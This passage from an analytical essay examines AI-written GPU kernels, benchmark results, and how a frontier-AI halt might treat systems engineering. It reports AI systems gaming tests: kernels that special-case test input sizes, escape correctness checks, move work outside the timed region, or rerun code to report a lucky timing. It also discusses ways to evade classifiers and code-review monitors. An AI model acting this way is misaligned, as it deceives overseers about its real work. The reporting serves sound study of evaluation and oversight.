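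These models can still be useful even though their kernels averaged 0.88x PyTorch's speed. A developer can keep PyTorch's kernel wherever the generated one is slower, and so gain speed on about half the tasks without losing any on the rest. Zhang and colleagues also gave each model five independent attempts with no feedback, which is not how anyone would use it for serious work. In BF16, where PyTorch uses Tensor Cores by default, GPT-5.5's kernels for sequences of operations were still 1.63 times as fast as PyTorch's.

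Other features of the test also make the models look better. Zhang and colleagues compared the models' kernels with plain PyTorch rather than with PyTorch's compiler, which already performs many of the same fusions. All the tasks run on one GPU and involve only the forward pass, so the scores don't cover attention gradients or communication between chips. Faster kernels can also use more memory, and 28% of GPT-5.5's kernels needed more than PyTorch did. The extra memory could make a large model too big for its chips.

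### When the system games the test

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system it said had written kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's. Outside users soon found that some of the kernels didn't do the work. One of them, listed as about 150 times as fast, was about three times slower. Sakana AI withdrew the claims and acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in how the test handled memory, which let some kernels escape the correctness check.

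This problem persists with better models. One KernelBench task is to write a kernel that replaces negative numbers with zero. The original test uses only inputs between 0 and 1, so the correct output is always the same as the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked whether its input had the dimensions used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged, which resulted in a speedup of 374x. The kernel did the calculation correctly for inputs of any other size, so a test that varied only the size would not have exposed the shortcut.

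Benchmark designers have responded in several ways:

- Zhang and colleagues keep the dimensions fixed but also test each kernel on inputs that they have tripled, shrunk to a hundredth or made negative. The negative inputs caught most of the cheating.
- KernelBench's own revision, version 0.1, uses larger problems and more varied random inputs, as Zhang and colleagues describe. A separate benchmark, robust-kbench, adds a language model that inspects the code.
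- *The FM Agent* (2025) tightened the permitted numerical error from 0.01 to 0.0001 and timed each kernel 128 times instead of 10.

These measures seem to work fairly well against the known tricks. After Zhang and colleagues applied their own, 453 kernels still beat PyTorch. They had two language models read those kernels, and both flagged the same six, four of which were cheats. But the four input patterns are now public, and a system that learned which hidden tests it had failed could adapt to them without fixing the underlying fault.

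Repeated timing also guards against mistaking a lucky measurement for a speedup. Anthropic reports that after one optimization task, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, most of them reruns of identical code in search of a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although it had written in its notes that the stable median was about 7.58. The difference is 1.4%, and an engineer may spend days on a gain of that size.

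### AlphaEvolve and Gemini

Benchmarks don't show whether AI-written kernels speed up real training runs. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made one matrix-multiplication kernel in Gemini 23% faster, mainly by finding a better way to divide the matrices into tiles, and that this cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time. On the 10^24 FLOP run from the first section, a 1% saving would be worth about $19,000.

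*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI agents for research, also lists data center scheduling, circuit design and the improvement of compiler-generated code among AlphaEvolve's uses. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve made a FlashAttention kernel 32% faster by editing the low-level code that the XLA compiler had produced for it. Engineers rarely edit such code by hand because it is hard to read and the compiler overwrites it. Meta has since built KernelEvolve, a system in which agents write kernels for the different kinds of AI chip that the company uses.

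In both of AlphaEvolve's examples, the system improved a method that people had already invented. Zhang and colleagues doubt that current models could invent something like FlashAttention, which took detailed reasoning about the hardware. But a system that only tunes and adapts known methods would still be valuable. Ouyang and colleagues point out that FlashAttention appeared five years after the transformer, and that adapting it to the H100's generation of chips took until two years after those chips came out. Automation could shorten such delays, and during a halt it would help people get full speed out of chips they already have.

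### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a much larger speedup. With each model release, the company gives the new model code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

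Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 disclosed a flaw in the test. Running time depended on the processor of the virtual machine, and earlier runs had received whatever processor happened to be available. Anthropic repeated the test on one fixed configuration, with about 30 trials per model:

| Model | First published | Repeated in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.99x | 3.95x |
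| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.5x | 6.55x |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.53x | 16.45x |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 51.91x | 60.81x |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | none | 32.64x |
| Claude Mythos 5 | none | 69.61x |

The June card lists Mythos Preview's earlier result as 42.42x, but the April card listed it as 51.91x. Neither the flaw nor this discrepancy changes the trend much. From Opus 4 to Mythos Preview, the speedup grew about 17-fold in the original figures and 15-fold in the repeated ones.

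Anthropic warns against reading these numbers as real training speedups, because they depend on how slow the starting code is. If a rewrite leaves the number of operations unchanged, a 52-fold gain requires original code that used less than 2% of the machine's peak speed. Frontier runs already use about 40%, so such a rewrite could not speed them up that much.

The task differs from frontier training in other ways. The time depends on the machine's central processor, which suggests that little or none of the arithmetic happens on a GPU. If so, the task doesn't involve GPU kernels. It also uses one small model on one machine, so it doesn't involve dividing a run among thousands of chips or recovering when some of them fail. The result does show that models have become much better at the cycle of rewriting, running and timing code, which is the same on any hardware.

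A separate Anthropic task, which does ask for a faster kernel, shows how quickly gains become harder to find. Mythos 5's best result was a 431x speedup. Anthropic equates 200x with eight hours of expert work and 300x with 40 hours, so going from 200x to 300x takes an expert four times as long as reaching 200x. A frontier developer's kernels have already had at least 40 hours of expert work, and usually many more.

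The scores also depend on how long a model keeps optimizing. Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, which reached 50.67x. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 usually accepted its result after one further round of optimization, although its best attempts came close to those of Opus 4.7. In April, Anthropic also found that Mythos Preview had cheated in some trials by moving the real calculation into a function that ran outside the timed part of the program, so the timer measured only a lookup. Anthropic excluded those trials.

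Large gains in engineers' productivity need not speed up AI research by the same amount. Technical staff at Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but the company estimated that it sped up overall progress there by less than a factor of two, partly because researchers still need computing power to test promising ideas at scale. This bottleneck should limit kernel work less than most research, since most kernel tests can run on a single GPU.

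### Could monitoring recognize kernel work?

As Barnett argues, restrictions that focus on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research. Under a halt, governments could respond by monitoring how people use the permitted models, and Scher proposes several ways to do this. Kernel work is a hard case for all of them, because the same request can serve a banned purpose or an innocent one.

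One proposal is to run automated classifiers on everything users ask a model and all its responses. Scher notes that AI companies already screen for other prohibited uses and could add AI research without much trouble. Proving to foreign inspectors that the screening covered every chip would be much harder. Users could also disguise their requests.

An honest request for a kernel may not contain the information a classifier needs to identify the kernel's purpose. A user who wants a faster matrix multiplication could be simulating molecules, running a chatbot or training a new model. A request for attention gradients would point to machine learning, since only machine learning uses them. But the backward pass of an ordinary layer consists of two more matrix multiplications, so someone could obtain kernels for most of a training step without mentioning training.

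Anthropic has tried a version of this screening. Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 for general use, has classifiers that detect attempts to accelerate frontier AI development. Anthropic gives building pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and AI chip design as examples, but doesn't mention kernels. It says it put coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner, so the classifiers probably stop some legitimate work. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to Opus 4.8 instead. That model made the training code 33 times as fast in the company's own test, so users whose requests are flagged can still get very good help with optimization, though not from the best model.

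An AI code reviewer with access to a company's whole codebase and experiment logs could check whether a training program calls a new kernel, which a single conversation would seldom reveal. Scher worries that some code could skip review, or that someone could trick the reviewing model or train it to overlook violations. Inspectors would have to rule out each of these.

If the rules allowed exact kernels, code review could also separate them from new learning methods by comparing each kernel with a reference implementation. On KernelBench, GPT-5.5's shortcut behaved one way on inputs of the test's size and another way on all other inputs. A developer might use the same trick to defeat the comparison, hiding a new form of attention that runs only at the real model's dimensions. Reviewers would therefore have to read the code and choose their own test inputs, including some with the dimensions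 of the actual training run.

Scher's third proposal would limit chips to approved models. It can't distinguish one use of a model from another, so it would have to exclude any model that was good enough at restricted research. A model that can write a fast kernel for a weather simulation can also write one for AI training, so officials couldn't allow one use without the other. Scher discusses filtering training data, making models unlearn particular skills and training them to refuse, but says none of these methods is robust yet. Elsewhere he suggests that an agreement could prevent such models from being trained, for instance by capping computer code at 5% of the training data. That would make future models worse at all kinds of programming.

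Two of Scher's other mechanisms would probably miss kernel work. Inspectors could test models for unexplained gains in ability, but an exact kernel doesn't make a model more capable unless the developer also trains it for longer. They could also look for suspicious patterns in a chip's power draw and memory use. But an automated search for a faster kernel compiles and times thousands of small programs, and it would look much the same if the programs were for encryption, as in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*.

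Of these checks, only code review could regularly tell ordinary performance engineering from restricted work, and only after someone had defined the difference.

### Chips that nobody monitors

Monitoring works only on chips that inspectors know about, and Scher considers secret data centers the hardest challenge for any research restriction. Optimizing kernels takes few chips. According to Barnett, the weights of the top open models take up about 1 TB. The MIRI draft agreement would let anyone keep a cluster with up to 1,280 GB of memory outside monitored facilities, so such a model could fit with a little room left for the kernels it was testing. Kimi K2.6, whose weights anyone can download, already beat PyTorch on about 41% of the KernelBench tasks without any feedback.

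The same cluster could then use the kernels for training. AI systems that write kernels could help a small group cut the time for a 10^24 FLOP training run from about two years toward the eight months possible with FP4 and exceptional kernels, without hiring any of the few people who can now write them.

Among other measures, Scher proposes that governments try to keep capable models from spreading before a halt begins. This wouldn't affect models that developers have already released. Barnett thinks that even if a model had never left its developer, it could be infeasible to prove to other countries that every copy was gone.

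## Should a definition of capability research include systems engineering?

Governments drafting a halt on frontier AI could treat systems engineering in four ways:

- Restrict all research that makes training cheaper, including work on kernels, compilers and number formats.
- Leave systems engineering alone and rely on the training cap and the cluster limit.
- Restrict it only when it changes what a model learns or makes new kinds of model possible.
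- Allow the research, but control which techniques large training runs may use.

On balance, the evidence favors allowing research on exact kernels and compilers while controlling what large runs use, as long as research on learning algorithms stays restricted. The main argument for a wider restriction concerns what could happen if someone breaks the agreement.

### Restricting everything that makes training cheaper

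The wording of Article VIII in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* comes closest to a full restriction, since it covers any gain in the efficiency of AI development. The underlying reason, according to Scher and colleagues, is that dangerous training is much harder to prevent when it needs only a few chips. They mainly have learning algorithms in mind, but a kernel that raises utilization also reduces the number of chips needed. The cap of 10^24 FLOP would still apply, but with FP4 and exceptional kernels, an unmonitored cluster of the permitted size could reach it in eight months instead of two years.

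A cap also does nothing against a country that has stopped obeying it. Scher and colleagues use "breakout" for an attempt to build superintelligence before anyone can intervene, and discuss the worry that leaving existing chips in place makes breakout too fast. Suppose a country expels the inspectors from a data center with 10,000 H100s and starts a run of 10^26 FLOP. At 40% utilization, the run takes 293 days in BF16 but 146 in FP8, so using FP8 halves the time other countries have to respond.

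*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long an agreement could survive this kind of threat. In the model, two countries pause AI development, with one six months behind the other, while the world's computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the trailing country secretly resumes research at the start of the pause, it catches up with the frozen frontier in 12 months. If it resumes two years into the pause, it catches up in 5.74 months. With less warning, each country has to spend more on monitoring. In Gan's main example, which uses illustrative numbers, that cost exceeds the benefit of cooperating after 18.9 months.

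Gan counts only hardware as computing power, but faster software would enter the model in the same way. If systems work doubled the speed of the secret research, that would equal six months of hardware growth, and cooperation would break down around month 13.

However, computing power in the model grows fourfold each year, while utilization in large runs rose only about 1.2x a year between GPT-3 and Llama 3.1. Slowing the growth in chips would therefore gain much more time than stopping kernel research. A country that breaks the agreement can also have its own engineers or AI models work on kernels. A ban would deny it other people's published work, which might delay it by some months.

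Faster software would also speed up experiments, including forbidden ones. Josephson's (2025) guest essay for Epoch AI, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, separates innovations that help at any scale from those that help mainly at large scale, such as the transformer. He estimates that the second kind supplied perhaps 99% of the gain from better algorithms. If so, systems work could help a small hidden cluster test ideas it otherwise couldn't. Sanderson and colleagues, whose experiments the essay describes, conclude that oversight has to cover algorithmic research as well as hardware.

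### How much compute an innovation takes

We can use Barnett's list of 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 to estimate how much a hidden research group would gain from faster software. For each innovation, he used the original paper to calculate the total number of operations and the combined peak speed of the researchers' chips. The total covers every model they trained, including versions trained only to test one component. The transformer, for example, took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight older GPUs.

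His entries for systems work vary enormously. The last column converts the chips' speed at 989 trillion FLOP/s per H100:

| Innovation | Total operations (FLOP) | Peak speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier memory-saving version of attention | 1.95 × 10^18 | 123 | 0.1 |
| FlashAttention | 6.22 × 10^20 | 2,540 | 2.6 |
| GPipe | 1.85 × 10^21 | 16,189 | 16 |
| FP8-LM, an 8-bit training method | 1.08 × 10^23 | 15,824 | 16 |
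| ZeRO | negligible | 50,000 | 51 |
| Context parallelism, which splits long texts across chips | 9.65 × 10^20 | 400,000 | 404 |

Exactly half of the 36 innovations took less than 10^21 FLOP, including nine that took almost none. Barnett also reports that about half needed less than 8 H100s, but this result is weaker because his table gives a peak speed for only 23 innovations, 13 of which fall below 8 H100s. Ten of the 13 innovations without a listed speed took more than 10^22 FLOP, so their developers probably used larger clusters. The true share below 8 H100s may be closer to 40%.

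Barnett points out that published papers leave out failed experiments and often later, larger tests, so developers spent more than his totals. But the totals can also exceed what the research required, because well-funded laboratories had little reason to economize.

FlashAttention is a good example. At 40% utilization, the hardware in the table would take a week to perform 6.22 × 10^20 FLOP. By Barnett's method, that total comes from the models the researchers trained to demonstrate the kernel's benefits. The kernel itself needed far less. One forward and backward pass through attention in the GPT-2 test takes 75 billion operations, so timing it a thousand times takes 7.5 × 10^13 operations, less than a millionth of the total.

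How much a doubling in speed would help hidden research on other innovations depends on how patient the researchers are:

| Operations available for one innovation | Innovations within reach, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP, or under 4 days on 8 H100s | 18 |
| 2 × 10^21 FLOP | 21 |
| 10^23 FLOP, or a year on 8 H100s | 29 |
| 2 × 10^23 FLOP | 35 |

These counts ignore how many chips each innovation needs at once. Doubling the smaller budget adds three innovations, and only one, a way of saving memory in attention, changes the model's architecture. Doubling the larger budget adds six, including DeepSeek's versions of mixture-of-experts and attention, which matter much more. So the argument about experiments has some merit for a group willing to spend months on one idea. But a group that tests one idea a year is still a slow competitor, and the compute used for new innovations has been growing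 2.5-fold each year, faster than systems gains could offset.

### Whether inspectors could find kernel research

Scher considers clusters below 8 H100s "effectively undetectable". Engineers can develop most kernels on one chip, so inspectors can't find this work by looking for computing power.

Research on parallelism is easier to detect. Only one of Barnett's nine innovations for training across many chips used less than 8 H100s, compared with four of the six other systems innovations whose hardware is known. So a ban on systems research would be easiest to verify for parallelism schemes, most of which are exact, and hardest to verify for kernels.

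A ban could still work without reliable detection. Scher expects criminal penalties, lost funding and social stigma to cut the effort spent on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the estimate speculative. Most companies obey the law, and employees can report those that don't. A ban would probably stop open kernel work at former AI developers.

It would work less well elsewhere, because many engineers have innocent reasons to make matrix multiplication faster. Someone tuning a library for weather forecasts wouldn't feel any stigma, and colleagues would have nothing to report. A secret project could present its kernel work as the same kind of tuning. Governments might also hide such work in classified programs. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett notes that states that refuse to let inspectors into military data centers may also deny them access to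 classified research.

A full restriction would also put many more people under suspicion. Scher and colleagues think monitoring is feasible partly because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. They estimate that the main AI hardware companies employ around a million people, and some of those people write compilers and matrix libraries. Article IX of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would allow officials to track the jobs and whereabouts of people working in areas adjacent to restricted research. Applying this to compiler engineers around the world would impose a heavy burden to prevent gains that have a ceiling. Scher and colleagues hope for "negligible collateral damage outside of AI", which a full restriction would make very hard to achieve.

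### Leaving systems work out and tightening the limits

The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* lowers its thresholds as algorithms improve, rather than restricting research. This approach suits systems engineering well because simulations, weather models and existing AI services could keep getting faster, and inspectors would have to check only chips and training runs.

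Hardware also limits how much systems engineering can gain. That maximum gain now rises with every new chip, but it would mostly stop rising during a halt, because Scher and colleagues would restrict the design of more efficient AI chips. Drafters could then assume perfect software from the start and set the cluster limit at 4 H100-equivalents instead of 16.

Such a low limit would be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so a cluster of four costs roughly $125,000. Many more universities and small companies would own a cluster of that size, so inspectors would have many more to find.

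A ban on kernel research would be even harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because a hidden cluster needs power and space, while anyone can copy a kernel in seconds. A government that can't find four chips is unlikely to find an engineer using one of them. Lowering the limit therefore seems the better response, even if officials enforce it imperfectly.

A definition that excludes systems work would need one exception, for low-communication training methods such as DiLoCo. These methods help developers split a forbidden run among several clusters, and lowering the cluster limit would only partly prevent that. Officials would also need to test what a change does to the model, so that developers couldn't present new learning methods as systems work.

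### Restricting only what changes the model

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett writes that restrictions should ideally target research that increases general AI capabilities. An exact kernel doesn't increase those capabilities, so a test based on what the model learns would exempt it but cover new architectures, optimizers and sparse attention. Officials could apply the test to a kernel by checking its outputs against a reference implementation.

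Josephson's figures fit this division. He reports a combined gain of 3.5x on a small model from three innovations that help at any scale: layer normalization, rotary position embeddings (which encode each token's position) and FlashAttention. Sanderson and colleagues give FlashAttention a score of 1, so the 3.5x must come from the other two, both of which change the model. A restriction on changes to the model would have covered the whole gain without restricting the FlashAttention kernel.

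The restricted definition becomes too broad if it also covers work that makes new kinds of model possible. Mamba's update rule would have been too slow to use without its kernel, which is a good reason to treat the two as one piece of research. But GPipe also made far larger models possible, without changing the result of the training computation. Almost any speedup lets someone train a model they couldn't train before, so the definition would again include almost all systems engineering.

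A narrower wording would avoid this by restricting a kernel only if it serves an architecture that officials haven't approved. Engineers could keep improving kernels for ordinary transformers, but the first kernel for a design like Mamba would need permission. GPipe would be legal, and the training cap would limit how large a model anyone could usefully train with it.

### Controlling use instead of research

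Scher explains why checking large training runs is useful even when inspectors can't find the research behind them. A group that breaks the rules might test ideas on a small secret cluster, but it would want to train the final model on a large one, which inspectors are likely to know about. If inspectors review the code that runs on large clusters, the group can't use its discoveries where they would help most. The whitelist that Scher and colleagues propose works this way, although they combine it with research restrictions.

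A whitelist alone would be risky for learning algorithms because it applies only above 10^22 FLOP. If research continued freely and the operations needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, then after three years developers could, without permission, use 10^22 FLOP to train a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP today. An exact kernel doesn't have this effect, because a run of 10^22 FLOP produces the same model however quickly it finishes. This is the main reason to allow open research on kernels but not on optimizers.

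A whitelist can't stop someone from using a published kernel on a hidden cluster or after breaking the agreement. Only the cluster limit and chip monitoring can reduce those risks, and both would be needed even if kernel research were illegal.

### A 4-bit recipe and a long-context kernel

Two cases are hard to classify under any of these rules. One is an FP4 training recipe that runs twice as fast as FP8 but leaves the model's loss 1% higher than BF16 would. The other is an exact kernel that makes much longer contexts practical.

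| Rule | 4-bit recipe | Long-context kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict everything that cuts cost | Restricted | Restricted |
| Leave systems work out | Allowed, but the cluster limit must assume FP4 | Allowed, and the extra operations count toward the cap |
| Restrict changes to the model | Unclear: the model changes, but for the worse | Unclear: the kernel is exact, but developers will train different models |
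| Control use in large runs | Needs approval above 10^22 FLOP | Needs approval once, with a possible limit on context length |

The 4-bit recipe gets only about 0.8x as much out of each operation, but it runs twice as fast, so on a cluster of fixed size it yields a gain of about 1.6x. If officials restricted every change to what a model learns, they would restrict the recipe because it makes models slightly worse, which is hard to justify. It would make more sense to restrict methods that get more capability out of each operation. The recipe would then be legal, and officials would have to address its speed through the cluster limit.

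That test takes a lot of compute, because short runs can rank 4-bit recipes in the wrong order. But the need for compute also makes research on number formats easier to control than research on kernels. FP8-LM took about 170 times as many operations as FlashAttention. Its runs would occupy 16 H100s for more than six months in BF16 at 40% utilization. A rule about use would already cover much of this research, because long tests of a new format exceed 10^22 FLOP. A ban would also come late, because NVIDIA has already published a 4-bit method, so officials could restrict only improvements to it.

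The long-context kernel is hard to classify because one cannot tell from its code how developers will use it. They can use it to train an ordinary model faster or to make training a long-context model practical. The benefit of longer contexts also varies a lot. In the FlashAttention experiments, training the small GPT-2 on contexts four times as long took a third longer. According to a scaling fit that Charles and colleagues made on other models, roughly a third more compute would have reduced error by the same amount, so spending the extra time on a larger run would have worked about as well. The gain was much clearer on tasks with long inputs, such as classifying court cases.

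A cap on training compute already limits this use to some extent. Very long contexts can more than double the operations per token, so a developer who chooses them has to train on much less text to stay under the same cap. The cap has this effect only if officials count the attention operations, which the usual shortcut for estimating compute leaves out.

Restrictions on long-context research would apply very unevenly in practice. Context parallelism serves the same purpose as a memory-saving kernel, and by Barnett's figures, developing it took about one and a half times as many operations as developing FlashAttention. But it used roughly 400 H100s' worth of chips instead of fewer than three, so inspectors would probably notice the work on context parallelism and miss the work on FlashAttention. If officials consider long contexts dangerous, they could approve exact attention in general and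 set a maximum context length for runs above 10^22 FLOP. Inspectors could read the context length directly from the training code.
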